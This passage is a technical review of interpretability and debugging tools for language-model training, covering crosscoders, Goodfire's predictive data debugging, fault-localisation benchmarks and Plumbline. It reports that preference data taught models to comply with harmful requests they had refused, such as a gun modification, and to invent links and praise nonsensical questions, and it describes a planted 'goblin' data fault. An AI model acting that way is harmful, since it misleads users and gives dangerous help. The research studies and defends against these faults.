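In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) used crosscoders to study how language models learn grammar during pre-training. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on the middle layer of three open models, Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and BLOOM-1B. For each model, they picked four checkpoints around the times when its grammar scores or activations changed most. In Pythia, accuracy at matching verbs to their subjects rose from about 50% (chance) to more than 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training.

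They then estimated how much each feature contributes to the right choice of verb. Their measure is

$$m=\log p(\text{wrong verb})-\log p(\text{right verb})$$

and a feature's effect $E_c$ is the change in $m$ when the feature is set to zero in checkpoint $c$. Dividing $|E_c|$ by the sum over all the checkpoints gives each checkpoint's share of the feature's importance. These are four of the features in Pythia:

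| The feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| "man", including in "manned" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early features mostly responded to particular pieces of words, and later ones to grammatical categories. New features kept appearing after accuracy had levelled off, so anyone relying on the accuracy curve would have thought this part of training was over. In BLOOM, which learned from text in many languages, an early feature for main verbs worked only in English, while later features often worked in several languages. Hindi shared few features with the other languages, and most of those were for punctuation.

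The dates are rough because a feature that is missing at 4 billion tokens and present at 286 billion could have formed at any point in almost 99% of the training up to then. The shares also ignore the sign of the effect, so a feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at the next counts as equally important at both. Bayazit and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients, so they may not be causal, and named the features by hand.

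Training a crosscoder on three checkpoints of a model with a billion weights took about 12 hours on one GPU. Bayazit and colleagues expect difficulties when comparing many checkpoints of models with more than 7 billion weights. Their results concern how grammar normally develops, since they did not set out to find a training fault.

### Dictionaries or neurons?

Researchers turned to dictionaries because neurons seemed impossible to read. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network has too few neurons for its features, so unrelated features share them, much as the three features above share two units. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was largely a misreading, and that tools can show the network's own neurons. He calls the essay a working hypothesis. Cammarata works at Goodfire, the company whose paper relies on a dictionary.

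Cammarata recalls that in 2023 a rater at Anthropic gave the median neuron of a small language model 0 points out of 14 for interpretability, and that his own project at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. But in preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a much newer model, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. He estimates that about 7% have two related jobs and that 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

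He attributes many apparent mixtures to how neurons grow during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think these examples were unrelated, so checkpoints are useful evidence here. He also retrained InceptionV1 with architectural improvements, keeping the size and data the same. In the last layer, almost none of the original's neurons were easy to interpret, compared with 99% to 100% in the new version.

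Cammarata acknowledges that these percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation the auditor includes. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats. In their prediction tests, Zimmermann and colleagues found no such improvement in newer image classifiers. Cammarata used better tools and studied different networks, but a similar prediction test on language-model neurons would be stronger evidence than an auditor's judgement.

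Neurons have advantages over dictionaries for showing training, because they require no second network and introduce no reconstruction error. The same neuron also exists in every checkpoint, although its label may have to change if its function does. The case for dictionaries rests on what people have done with them. Bhalla and colleagues used one to predict the effects of training, but did not try the same prediction with neurons, so it is unclear whether the dictionary was necessary.

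### Predicting what preference training will change

Goodfire's method, predictive data debugging, checks a preference dataset for unwanted things a model might learn from it, before any training on it. Goodfire applied the method to Dolci, a dataset that Ai2, a US research institute, published with its open model Olmo 3. Dolci contains about 260,000 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. The training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the chosen answers more likely relative to the rejected ones.

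The prediction works as follows:

1. Run all the answers through the model as it is before preference training, and record on what share of tokens each dictionary feature is active. Then sort the features into groups that tend to be active together. Bhalla and colleagues found 814 groups.
2. Sort the answer pairs into 512 topics by adding up the activity of each feature group in both answers. This step ignores which answer was chosen. Otherwise the topics would already contain the preference that the method is supposed to detect.
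3. Score each pair for each feature group. A feature counts as +1 if it is active on more than 1% of the tokens in the chosen answer but not in the rejected one, −1 in the opposite case, and 0 otherwise. The score is the average over the group. With ten features, six at +1 and one at −1, it is 0.5.
4. Subtract the average score outside the topic from the average inside it. This removes general differences, such as chosen answers being longer.
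5. Repeat the calculation on two halves of the data and discard results whose sign differs between them.

If refusals score strongly negative in a topic, DPO will probably make the model refuse less often there. To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci and compared its answers before and after DPO. The predicted changes in the feature groups accounted for 90% of the variation in the actual changes ($R^2=0.9$). A second version, which starts from a type of prompt and measures how the answers to it differ, reached an $R^2$ of 0.58. Its prompt groups often cover only about 0.1% of the data, too little to have a noticeable effect on the model.

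The impressive $R^2$ of 0.9 comes from testing Llama trained on Olmo's data, with prompts taken from that same data. The method also used the same dictionary to predict the outcome and to measure it. The result therefore shows that the method can forecast changes in its own features, which is easier than forecasting how often a model will do something harmful.

### Tracing harmful answers to training examples

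The interface shows a map of feature groups beside a map of topics. Clicking a feature group shows the topics where the chosen answers contain it most and least, and the user can then open individual pairs. Goodfire's public data explorer lists an effect size for each link between a group and a topic and marks whether the link passed the test on two halves.

Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (June 2026) traces the change in refusals to preference pairs in which the chosen answer complies with a harmful request and the rejected answer refuses. One example is set in a fictional world called "Cyberia", where the user asks a rogue AI to find a drug dealer. The model learned to comply with such requests. Before DPO, it refused to explain an illegal gun modification for a supposed thriller, but afterward it tried to help.

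Ai2 says this tracing was possible because it publishes the individual answers, intermediate checkpoints and training recipes. Outsiders have none of these for most commercial models.

### What the fixes cost

To fix the problem, Bhalla and colleagues used neither the dictionary nor neurons. They subtracted a model's average activations on harmless prompts from those on harmful ones, which gives a single "refusal direction", and scored every answer by how far its activations point that way. They tried three fixes:

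- **Filtering** removes the pairs in which the rejected answer looks most like a refusal compared with the chosen one. The 5% setting drops about 13,000 pairs.
- **Steering** subtracts the refusal direction from the activations while the model trains on selected answers, so that the weights have to learn to refuse more strongly to compensate.
- **Reward shaping** keeps all the pairs but changes how much the model learns from each.

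With reward shaping, the loss for one pair is

$$L=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\Delta+\lambda(s^+-s^-)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, $\Delta$ measures how far training has already moved the model toward the chosen answer, $\beta$ is a constant, and $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the refusal scores of the chosen and rejected answers. The pressure to learn from the pair is proportional to $1-\sigma(\cdot)$. At the start $\Delta=0$, so in ordinary DPO the pressure is 0.5 for every pair. With $\lambda=-2$, it falls to 0.12 for a pair where $s^+-s^-=-1$, because the chosen answer complies, and rises to 0.88 where the difference is +1.

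These are the results for two Olmo models. The third column comes from harmless requests that resemble attempts to trick the model.

| Model and training | Harmful responses | Harmless requests answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B before DPO | 12.0% | 89.6% | 54.1% |
| Ordinary DPO | 13.2% | 98.0% | 62.9% |
| DPO with steering | 9.4% | 91.6% | 62.7% |
| DPO with filtering | 5.8% | 93.2% | 63.3% |
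| DPO with reward shaping | 1.4% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B before DPO | 9.0% | 90.0% | 58.8% |
| Ordinary DPO | 14.3% | 100.0% | 69.8% |
| DPO with steering | 11.6% | 99.6% | 70.1% |
| DPO with filtering | 5.1% | 97.6% | 68.8% |
| DPO with reward shaping | 3.4% | 96.4% | 68.9% |

The fixes lower accuracy by at most one percentage point compared with ordinary DPO. Refusals are a bigger drawback. With reward shaping, the 7B model refused almost one in five harmless requests. Bhalla and colleagues tried several settings for that model and reported the best, so the results look somewhat better than a developer should expect. They tried only one setting of each fix on the 32B model, which makes those results more convincing.

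Filtering left both models with fewer harmful responses than they had before DPO, probably because training on the remaining pairs still makes the models more likely to refuse. On Llama-3.1-8B, it only brought harmful responses back down to 15.6%, about the rate before DPO.

### Where the fixes failed

The same paper describes four narrower behaviours that Llama-3.1-8B learned from Dolci. One was a preference for a genre of fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. Researchers would be unlikely to think of testing for this, so finding it is a good argument for the method. Removing the behaviour was harder than finding it. Each row below uses 100 prompts, and lower numbers are better.

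| Behaviour | Before DPO | After DPO | Best fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the benchmark behind an anonymous description | 8% | 25% | 23% |
| Typical elements of the fish stories (average rating) | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 |
| Invented web links on sensitive topics | 37 | 412 | 354 |
| Praise for nonsensical physics questions (rating) | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 |

Only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant, and it required removing 9,732 pairs. Removing the suspicious group of prompts made the first two behaviours slightly worse, when it should have eliminated them if those pairs were the whole cause. Bhalla and colleagues suspect that related examples elsewhere taught the model the same behaviours, and they found a much larger group of the fish stories in the supervised fine-tuning data. A display can therefore show examples that match a behaviour without showing everything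 that causes it.

Goodfire also describes a test with a planted fault. The team rewrote about 5% of the training data to mention goblins, and the model then mentioned them in about half its answers. Goodfire says its pipeline identified and removed this "goblin mode", but in the paper the team already knew about the goblins and built a detector for them from purpose-written examples. The experiment shows that the fixes can suppress a known behaviour, but it doesn't test whether a user would have discovered it.

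### Evidence from other teams

Other researchers have confirmed part of the safety result. Sun, Conmy and Engels found in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* that safety-related values in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct rose during supervised fine-tuning and fell during DPO. They predicted the changes in values from the dataset alone, by comparing the activations for the answers with directions that represent values. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.741. Their method is related to Goodfire's but not the same, so the agreement is more informative than a repeat of Goodfire's method would be.

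Predicting the size of a change is difficult. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) describes another method that predicts, before training, how a model will behave afterwards. For Qwen2.5-32B and a dataset that secretly teaches a preference for pandas, the method predicted a rate of 23.2%, but the actual rate was 63.4%. The prediction would still have been a useful warning, because searching the data for keywords had predicted no change. Unlike predictive data debugging, this method requires the user to know which behaviour to ask about.

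Simpler measurements sometimes predict the effects of training better than internal ones. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) tested how well different measures predict which individual answers DPO will change. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, an internal direction scored 0.636, while the probabilities the model gave to the competing answers scored 0.718. Adding the direction to the probabilities barely changed the score. The distance the weights moved during training was also a poor predictor of how much behaviour changed.

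The evidence on filtering is mixed. In an earlier experiment on Olmo 2 7B, Goodfire's *Probe based data attribution* reports that removing flagged preference pairs reduced one harmful behaviour by 63%, and swapping their labels reduced it by 78%. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a more sceptical test on fine-tuning data for Olmo, ranks 25,000 examples by their likely contribution to a behaviour, removes the highest-ranked, retrains the model and compares the result with random removal. The methods it tests include variants of one from Goodfire, and it finds that filtering works much worse than expected.

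### Silico: an agent runs the experiments

In April 2026 Goodfire introduced Silico, a platform in which an AI agent plans and runs interpretability experiments on a customer's model and reports the results. Earlier gray-box tools have a fixed set of displays, and the user chooses what to inspect. With Silico, the user can ask why a model fails at something and leave the choice of measurements largely to the agent. That would help people who lack the time or expertise to search through 65,000 features, but they would see results only from the experiments the agent chose to run.

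According to Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software*, Silico can run health checks for problems such as undertraining and feature collapse "before they impact downstream performance". The piece gives no detection or false alarm rates for these checks. In June 2026, Goodfire was building predictive data debugging into the platform and still planned to add live views of which concepts a training run is strengthening.

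Goodfire's Silico costs enterprise customers $1,000 per user per month, according to *Thinking in Silico*, The Cognitive Revolution's introduction to an interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam. Silico began as an internal tool, and Goodfire planned special prices and grants for safety researchers.

### Goodfire's work inside OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Goodfire and three other outside assessors. Under the terms, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Goodfire will place interpretability researchers inside OpenAI and use its own platform to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. The main aim is "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment", so the work could test gray-box tools on some of the largest training runs.

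The terms limit what outsiders will learn from it. Assessors get access to some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, such as checkpoints and training data, depending on what each assessment needs. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but notes that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. He thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work.

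## Can software find a training fault from the recorded signals?

Software can often detect from recorded signals that a training run has gone wrong, but it is much worse at identifying the cause (fault localisation). The most successful tools so far read the program's code or compare the run with a trusted reference, instead of only monitoring the loss, weights and gradients.

### Rules for recorded values

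*An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (Humbatova, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes how a tool called DeepLocalize looks for symptoms of faults while a network trains. The developer adds a callback, which is code that runs at set moments, such as after each batch. The callback records the loss, accuracy, weights, gradients and activations, and DeepLocalize compares these with a list of symptoms from earlier research. If a gradient is no longer a valid number, for example, DeepLocalize stops the run and reports the layer, the training step and whether the error arose in the forward or the backward pass.

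The layer that shows a symptom isn't always the source of the fault. For example, a learning rate that is too high affects every layer, but the first invalid number may appear in any one of them. DeepDiagnosis, which extends DeepLocalize, therefore links symptoms to likely causes. If the weight updates in the first layer vanish, it recommends adding or removing a layer or replacing the sigmoid function. This advice would have suited the sigmoid network in the Cockpit experiments. For some other symptoms, such as a numerical error in the weight updates, DeepDiagnosis may give no advice.

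AutoTrainer also tries to repair the network. It has rules for five symptoms: vanishing gradients, exploding gradients, units stuck at zero, an oscillating loss and slow convergence. It works like this:

1. Continue training a finished but disappointing network, and record its loss, accuracy and gradients.
2. If a symptom appears, apply the first repair on a list for that symptom, such as a different activation function or learning rate.
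3. Train a little longer and check whether the symptom has gone.
4. If it has not, try the next repair. If none works, report failure.

A network can stop showing a symptom and still classify badly. In *Repairing DNN Architecture*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2023) found that random search, which tries random combinations of settings until time runs out, did significantly better than AutoTrainer.

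Rules also need thresholds, such as how far the loss may swing before it counts as oscillating, and a threshold that suits one network may be wrong for another. *DeepFD* (Cao, Wen and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. A tiny network was supposed to learn "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, but its accuracy stayed at about 50%. The learning rate and the loss function were unsuitable, and training ended too early. AutoTrainer found no problem in ten runs, because none of the five symptoms it checks for appeared. DeepLocalize reported an error in the gradient of the third layer, which was not one of the three faults.

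### Checking a program without training it

NeuraLint checks a program without using recorded signals. It converts the program into a graph of layers and settings and checks the graph against 23 rules. Some rules catch mistakes, such as neighbouring layers whose sizes do not match. Others encode good practice, such as making fully connected layers smaller toward the output.

One NeuraLint rule forbids giving all the weights in a layer the same starting value. If all the weights into and out of the clothing classifier's hidden layer started equal, its 128 units would compute the same activation and receive the same gradient, so they would stay identical throughout training and act as a single unit. A monitor might detect this after some training steps, but NeuraLint can detect it before training starts.

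The method can't detect a fault that depends on the data, such as wrong labels. NeuraLint also can't check a learning rate that the developer has chosen, because it accepts optimisers (the algorithms that update the weights) only with their default settings.

### How DeepFD learns to recognise faults

Cao and colleagues replaced hand-written rules with classifiers that learn from deliberately broken programs. They built DeepFD in five steps:

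1. Take 233 working programs and plant faults of five types: a wrong loss function, optimiser, activation function, learning rate or number of epochs. For example, they raised the learning rate to between 1 and 10, or divided the number of epochs by 10 to 50.
2. Train each program many times with and without the fault, and label it faulty only if its accuracy is significantly worse. Then try to add another fault, up to a total of five. This produced 4,460 altered programs.
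3. Record 20 quantities at intervals during training, such as the loss, how often it has risen, and whether the average weight has stopped changing.
4. Reduce the record of each quantity to eight statistics: the maximum, minimum, mean, median, variance, standard deviation, skewness and standard error. This gives 160 numbers for each run.
5. Train three kinds of classifier to predict the fault types from these numbers. DeepFD reports every type that at least one classifier predicts, so it misses fewer faults but raises more false alarms.

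All eight statistics ignore the order of the values. A loss that falls steadily from 0.6 to 0.2 has the same mean, variance and skewness as one that rises steadily from 0.2 to 0.6. Information about order has to come from other quantities, such as the number of times the loss has risen.

Only eight of DeepFD's 20 quantities use weights or gradients, and none uses activations. The other 12 come from the loss and accuracy, which most developers record anyway. Cao and colleagues did not test the two groups separately, so their results cannot show how much the internal signals contribute.

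### Precision and recall

Two measures are necessary to score a tool that names several faults at once. If $T$ is the set of true faults and $N$ the set that the tool names, then

$$\text{recall}=\frac{|T\cap N|}{|T|},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{|T\cap N|}{|N|}$$

Recall is the share of true faults that a tool reports, and precision is the share of reported faults that are true. Suppose the true faults are the learning rate and the loss function, and the tool reports the learning rate, the activation function and the optimiser. It has found one of the two true faults, so recall is 1/2. One of its three reported faults is true, so precision is 1/3.

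DeepFD named all three faults in the "exclusive or" program but also wrongly named the activation function, so its recall was 1 and its precision was 3/4. Perfect recall alone doesn't make a tool useful, because a tool that always named every possible fault would also have it.

Cao and colleagues used a more lenient measure in their own evaluation, counting a diagnosis as correct if it included at least one true fault. By this measure, DeepFD correctly diagnosed 27 of 52 faulty programs, and the best rival 14. DeepFD raised an alarm for 47 of the 52, so it was much better at detecting that a program was faulty than at identifying the fault. The detection result is hard to interpret, however, because every program in the test was faulty and a tool that always raises an alarm would have scored 52.

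### An independent comparison

In December 2024, Humbatova and colleagues published what they describe as the first third-party comparison of such tools. They tested DeepFD, DeepDiagnosis, NeuraLint and UMLAUT, which combines checks on the code with checks during training. The benchmark has 22 faulty programs. Thirteen contain one artificial fault each, in networks that classify handwritten digits, small photographs or news reports. The other nine contain real faults from Stack Overflow and come from a set of 58 programs that Cao and colleagues collected. The remaining 49 programs in that set did not reliably reproduce the reported fault and its repair.

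The tools did poorly when only one fix per program counted as correct. DeepFD had the best average recall, at 0.31, and NeuraLint had the best average precision, at 0.23.

But a program can have several correct fixes, because its settings interact. In the earlier example with one weight and the loss $L=x^2/2$, each step multiplies the weight by $1-\eta$. With a learning rate of 0.01, the weight falls from 1 to only 0.37 in 100 steps. Raising the learning rate to 0.1 brings it to 0.00003, and training for 1,000 steps at the original rate brings it to 0.00004. A tool can therefore correctly report either the learning rate or the number of epochs as the fault.

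Humbatova and colleagues searched for alternatives to the known fixes. Starting from each faulty program, they changed one setting at a time, trained every variant ten times and continued from the best five, for up to 48 hours. They accepted any variant that did at least as well on average as the known fix. They found alternatives for 18 of the 22 programs, with an average of 69 for the artificial faults and 28 for the real ones. They then scored each tool's recall against the accepted fix that best matched its answer.

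| Tool | Uses recorded signals | Recall, one fix | Precision, one fix | Recall, equivalent fixes | Precision, equivalent fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFD | Yes | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| NeuraLint | No | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| UMLAUT | Partly | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| DeepDiagnosis | Yes | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.26 |

(The 0.41 for DeepFD is the figure in the paper's abstract. The results for the individual programs average 0.37.)

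DeepFD performed best, but this is weak evidence that recorded signals help find faults. Its lead over NeuraLint, which never trains the network, was not statistically significant. NeuraLint took 9 seconds per program, while DeepFD took more than four and a half minutes because it trains 20 copies of each network. DeepFD also had an advantage on the real faults, because Cao and colleagues had chosen its five fault types to suit the collection those faults came from.

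DeepFD's recall may come largely from naming many fault types for each program. For the artificial faults, it named an average of 3.2 of the five types it can identify. The benchmark contains 27 faults of those types, excluding one program on which DeepFD did not run, and DeepFD named 10 of them. Picking the same number of types at random for each program would have found about 13. The sample is small, but DeepFD did no better than guessing when only one fix counted as correct. Its recall doubles when equivalent fixes also count, but the recall from random guessing would rise too, and Humbatova and colleagues do not report by how much.

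DeepDiagnosis, by contrast, named no usable fault for most of the programs. For 15 of the 22, it advised changing the last layer's activation function to softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. In two thirds of those cases, the layer already used softmax. Humbatova and colleagues removed such misleading advice before scoring, so the tool's precision score overstates how well it would have served a developer.

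### GPT-4 finds faults by reading the code

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025), in *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems*, gave the same 22 programs to GPT-4, a language model that newer ones have since surpassed. Its average recall was 0.84 and its precision 0.39 when measured against one accepted fix, rising to 0.91 and 0.46 when equivalent fixes also counted.

Kim and colleagues report that the prompt contained the faulty program and, except for little-known datasets, the task and the dataset's name. It also included a general hint that faults may lie in the design or the choice of settings and may lead to poor performance. They included no worked examples, to avoid steering GPT-4 toward particular faults, and they mention no loss curve, gradients or other measurements. GPT-4 was therefore doing the same kind of job as NeuraLint, so its high score is not evidence in favour of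 recorded signals.

GPT-4 may have remembered some of the answers, because the nine real faults come from public questions with public replies. Kim and colleagues respond that the artificial faults cannot have been in its training data. GPT-4's recall was 1.00 on those faults and 0.62 on the real ones (0.79 counting equivalent fixes), the opposite of what memorised replies would have produced. However, the artificial faults are easier because each program has only one. They also come from a public package of broken programs, so they could also have been in the training data.

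GPT-4 had probably seen many correct programs for these tasks as well. Handwritten digits, small photographs and Reuters news reports are standard teaching examples, so an odd setting stands out to anyone who knows the usual version. Kim and colleagues attribute the result to the huge amount of code that such models train on. This skill is useful but may not transfer to an unusual network with no standard version.

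Long answers explain only part of GPT-4's score. In the outputs that Kim and colleagues list, GPT-4 listed the number of epochs as a fault in 17 of the 22 programs, although it was a known fault in only five. But its lists for the artificial faults averaged 3.3 types, about as long as DeepFD's, and always included the planted fault. The precision is somewhat inflated because one author matched GPT-4's answers to fault types by hand, and vague recommendations that matched no type did not count as wrong.

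The benchmark also favours tools that read code, because every artificial fault is a wrong setting in the code. Kim and colleagues left out faults in the training data because the tools do not cover them. They did not compare GPT-4's performance with and without the recorded signals, so their results do not show whether the signals help it.

They also asked GPT-4 to repair the programs. Its median score was 1.0, where 0 means no improvement and 1 means as good as the known fix. Random search scored 0.55 and AutoTrainer 0.18. One AutoTrainer repair lowered a news classifier's accuracy from 39% to 23%.

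### Silent faults in language-model training

Silent faults are the best argument for looking inside a training run, because neither an error message nor the loss curve gives them away. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Plumbline*, describe a system that Amazon uses to find faults in language-model training before a long run begins. In September and October 2026, they applied it to five new models and three frameworks, which are software packages that spread training over many GPUs. They found 61 problems, of which 32 were silent. Three of these show how much can go wrong while the loss falls:

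- For GLM-5.3-Flash, the training code left the token that ends a reply out of the loss, so the model did not learn when to stop.
- For gpt-oss-20b, the loading code swapped the rows and columns of a weight matrix in each of 32 subnetworks. The matrices are square, so their shape gave nothing away.
- In another run, 92% of the sampled weights that a step should have changed kept their old values. The program stored the weights in a 16-bit format in which numbers near 0.02 are about 0.0001 apart. The learning rate was 0.000005, and an update of about that size rounds to nothing.

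Plumbline compares each part of training with a reference that does not come from the code under test. It compares the tokens with those from the model's official tokenizer, the loaded weights with the published ones, and the state of a resumed run with the state at the moment of saving. A separate group of checks follows whole runs to see whether they train stably to the end. Wen and colleagues report which method found each problem first:

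| Method | Problems found first | Silent ones |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing data, checkpoints and optimiser updates with a reference | 26 | 23 |
| Comparing one step's gradients and loss with a reference | 10 | 6 |
| Reading the code | 4 | 2 |
| Watching whole runs | 21 | 1 |

Comparison with a reference was the first method to reveal 29 of the 32 silent problems. Watching whole runs worked well for crashes, hangs and unstable training, but was almost never the first method to reveal a silent problem. At least 16 of the silent problems occurred in runs that passed this check.

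The gradient comparison shows when internal signals are most useful. It trains the first few layers of the model for one step in the framework, and again in the model's own published code. For each group of weights it computes

$$s=\frac{\lVert g-g_{\text{ref}}\rVert}{\lVert g_{\text{ref}}\rVert}$$

where $g$ is the gradient from the framework and $g_{\text{ref}}$ the one from the published code. Some difference is normal because of rounding and variation between runs. Plumbline therefore measures both and raises an alarm only if $s$ is more than four times the larger one.

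In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, some weights received eight times their proper gradient because the framework summed the contributions from eight GPUs twice. For these weights alone, $s$ would be 7. A histogram of the gradients might have looked normal, because nobody knows in advance how large a new model's gradients should be.

The alarm threshold has little room for error. In the cases Wen and colleagues examined, healthy steps stayed at or below 3.44 times the normal difference, and faulty steps that failed the check were at or above 4.35.

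Much of Plumbline's success does not come from looking inside the network. Eleven of the 29 problems were wrong tokens or wrong choices of which tokens count toward the loss, and Plumbline found most of these before any training. The comparison also understates what a person watching a run could catch, because the whole-run check does not include whether the loss has a plausible value. With the swapped matrices, the loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48. An experienced engineer might well have noticed, since giving each of roughly 200,000 possible tokens the same probability would produce a lower loss, about 12. Wen and colleagues did not run a monitor like DeepDiagnosis on the same jobs.

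The method also needs a reference to compare gradients against. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had no suitable published code for this comparison, so Plumbline gave no verdict on its layers. A team that invents a new kind of layer would have the same problem. The 61 problems also do not include any that the checks could not find.

A coding agent runs the checks and traces the causes of failures, while a person approves its plans and confirms each problem. The agent decides what to run but cannot change the rules for passing. In 50 of the 61 cases, the diagnosis identified the responsible code.

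### Can software foresee a failing run?

In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether software can predict failure from the usual training log. They used language models and other forecasters to try to distinguish 100 runs that eventually failed from 200 similar runs that did not, before the failures occurred.

They scored the forecasters by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failing run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Suppose two failing runs get scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two healthy ones get 0.5 and 0.1. The failing run has the higher score in three of the four failing-healthy pairs, so AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

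The two best language models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, predicted failures with an AUROC of 0.73 when the failure was 2% of the planned training budget away. At a lead of 10%, which would save much more computing time, the language models' AUROC was between 0.61 and 0.67. Two methods that extrapolate the loss curve were no better than chance.

Zhao and colleagues also set the alarms so that one healthy run in five would trigger a false alarm. At that setting, the best general-purpose monitor caught 41% of the failures using only statistics of the curve. It was a set of boosted trees, a classifier that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Language models with the full description and code caught 36%. If one run in ten fails, the boosted trees would flag about four failing runs and 18 healthy ones out of every 100, so stopping every flagged run would waste a lot of good work.

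These forecasters had the loss or reward curve, the settings, a description and the code, but no activations or per-layer gradients. The results show that failures are hard to predict from the ordinary log, and internal signals might do better. In the Cockpit run on CIFAR-100, a curvature measure changed steadily while the loss stayed flat, but this was only one run, and its training succeeded. Nobody has shown that such measures would have predicted these 100 failures.

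### Letting a model adjust a running job

In *AI Training Manager*, Rao and Advani (2026) let a language model act on the signals during training. At regular intervals, GPT-5.4 receives the current settings, recent measurements and evaluations, and a record of its earlier changes and their effects. It can leave the run alone or change certain settings, such as the learning rate, within fixed limits, but it cannot edit the weights or the code. A second model converts the decision into a standard format, and an ordinary program rejects any change outside the limits.

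In one experiment, Rao and Advani trained a small language model on only 2,000 children's stories instead of 20,000, so that it would overfit. With fixed settings, its loss on new stories first fell and then rose to 1.97. With the manager, which strengthened two safeguards against overfitting and adjusted the learning rate, the final loss was 54.3% lower, at 0.90. The manager also helped a simulated robot arm learn to reach its target safely. The arm's success rate rose from 41% to 71% when the original settings were too cautious and from 12% to 76% when they were too aggressive. These figures are all averages over three runs.

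Rao and Advani induced the failures themselves and gave the manager settings that could correct them. Overfitting is also one of the easiest faults to recognise, because the loss falls on the training data and rises on new data. A developer could have avoided much of the damage by keeping the checkpoint with the lowest loss on new stories. The story experiment did not compare the manager with that remedy, or with a version of the manager that received only the two loss curves, so the other measurements may have contributed nothing to the improvement.

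## Do practitioners debug better with these tools?

In a controlled trial, people found and fixed more bugs with UMLAUT, a tool that checks a training program against expert rules, than without it. There is much less evidence that displays of hidden layers help people debug, and several experiments with related displays found little or no benefit.

Most papers on gray-box tools rely on case studies in which the authors use their own tool, as the DeepTracker and DeepVisualInsight teams did. A case study can show that a tool makes a fault visible, but the authors usually know what to look for. Expert interviews add an outside view, but the experts may have only seen a demonstration, not debugged anything with the tool. Usability ratings measure whether people like a tool, and people can like a display that they misread. The best evidence comes from controlled trials that compare how many faults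 people find or fix with and without a tool.

### UMLAUT: a trial that counted bugs

Schoop, Huang and Hartmann (2021), in *UMLAUT*, describe a tool for programmers who are not experts in deep learning. The programmer adds three lines to a Keras program, and UMLAUT runs ten checks:

| Area | What UMLAUT looks for |
|---|---|
| Data | Inputs outside the range −1 to 1; invalid numbers in the input or loss; image dimensions in the wrong order; suspiciously high validation accuracy |
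| Architecture | No activation function between layers; no softmax before the loss; two activation functions on the last layer |
| Settings | A learning rate outside the range 0.0000001 to 0.01; signs of overfitting; a dropout rate that is too high |

Four of UMLAUT's checks examine the program before training, and six run during training. None of them uses the activations or gradients of a hidden layer, so UMLAUT shows less of a network's interior than most gray-box tools do.

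The results appear on a web page with loss and accuracy curves and a timeline of errors. Clicking an error highlights the epochs in which it occurred. Each message explains the problem and suggests a fix, often with code to copy, and some link to the suspicious line in the editor.

Schoop and colleagues tested UMLAUT with 14 graduate students and one undergraduate, all familiar with machine learning but not experts. They took a short program that classifies small photographs and made two faulty versions, neither of which produces an error message:

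- **Program A** had no softmax, a dropout rate of 80%, and pixel values from 0 to 255 that nobody had rescaled.
- **Program B** had a learning rate of −1,000 instead of 0.001, no activation functions between its layers, and validation images that were also in the training set.

Each participant had 15 minutes per program and used UMLAUT for one of them. The researchers varied which program came first and which one participants debugged with UMLAUT. In both conditions, participants worked in the same editor and could search the web. On average, they found 2.8 of the three bugs with UMLAUT and 1.8 without it. They fixed 2.5 with it and 1.5 without. Both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.004).

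This is good evidence that the messages help people, at least when they are correct. Each of the six bugs matches one of UMLAUT's ten checks, so the trial did not test how well people debug when the tool has no rule for their problem. UMLAUT missed most of the known faults in Humbatova and colleagues' comparison. The trial also can't show whether the curves helped, because participants got the curves and the messages together.

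One participant noticed a drawback of UMLAUT. When it pointed out errors, the participant was "less likely to scrutinize parts of the program" that it had not flagged, but without it felt compelled to read the program from top to bottom.

### iNNspector: from a family of models to a single unit

Spinner, Fürst and El-Assady (2024), in *iNNspector*, describe a tool that shows far more of the network. It links three levels:

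- **Models.** A tree shows how each version of a network developed from an earlier one.
- **Layers.** Double-clicking a model opens a diagram of its layers and the operations inside them.
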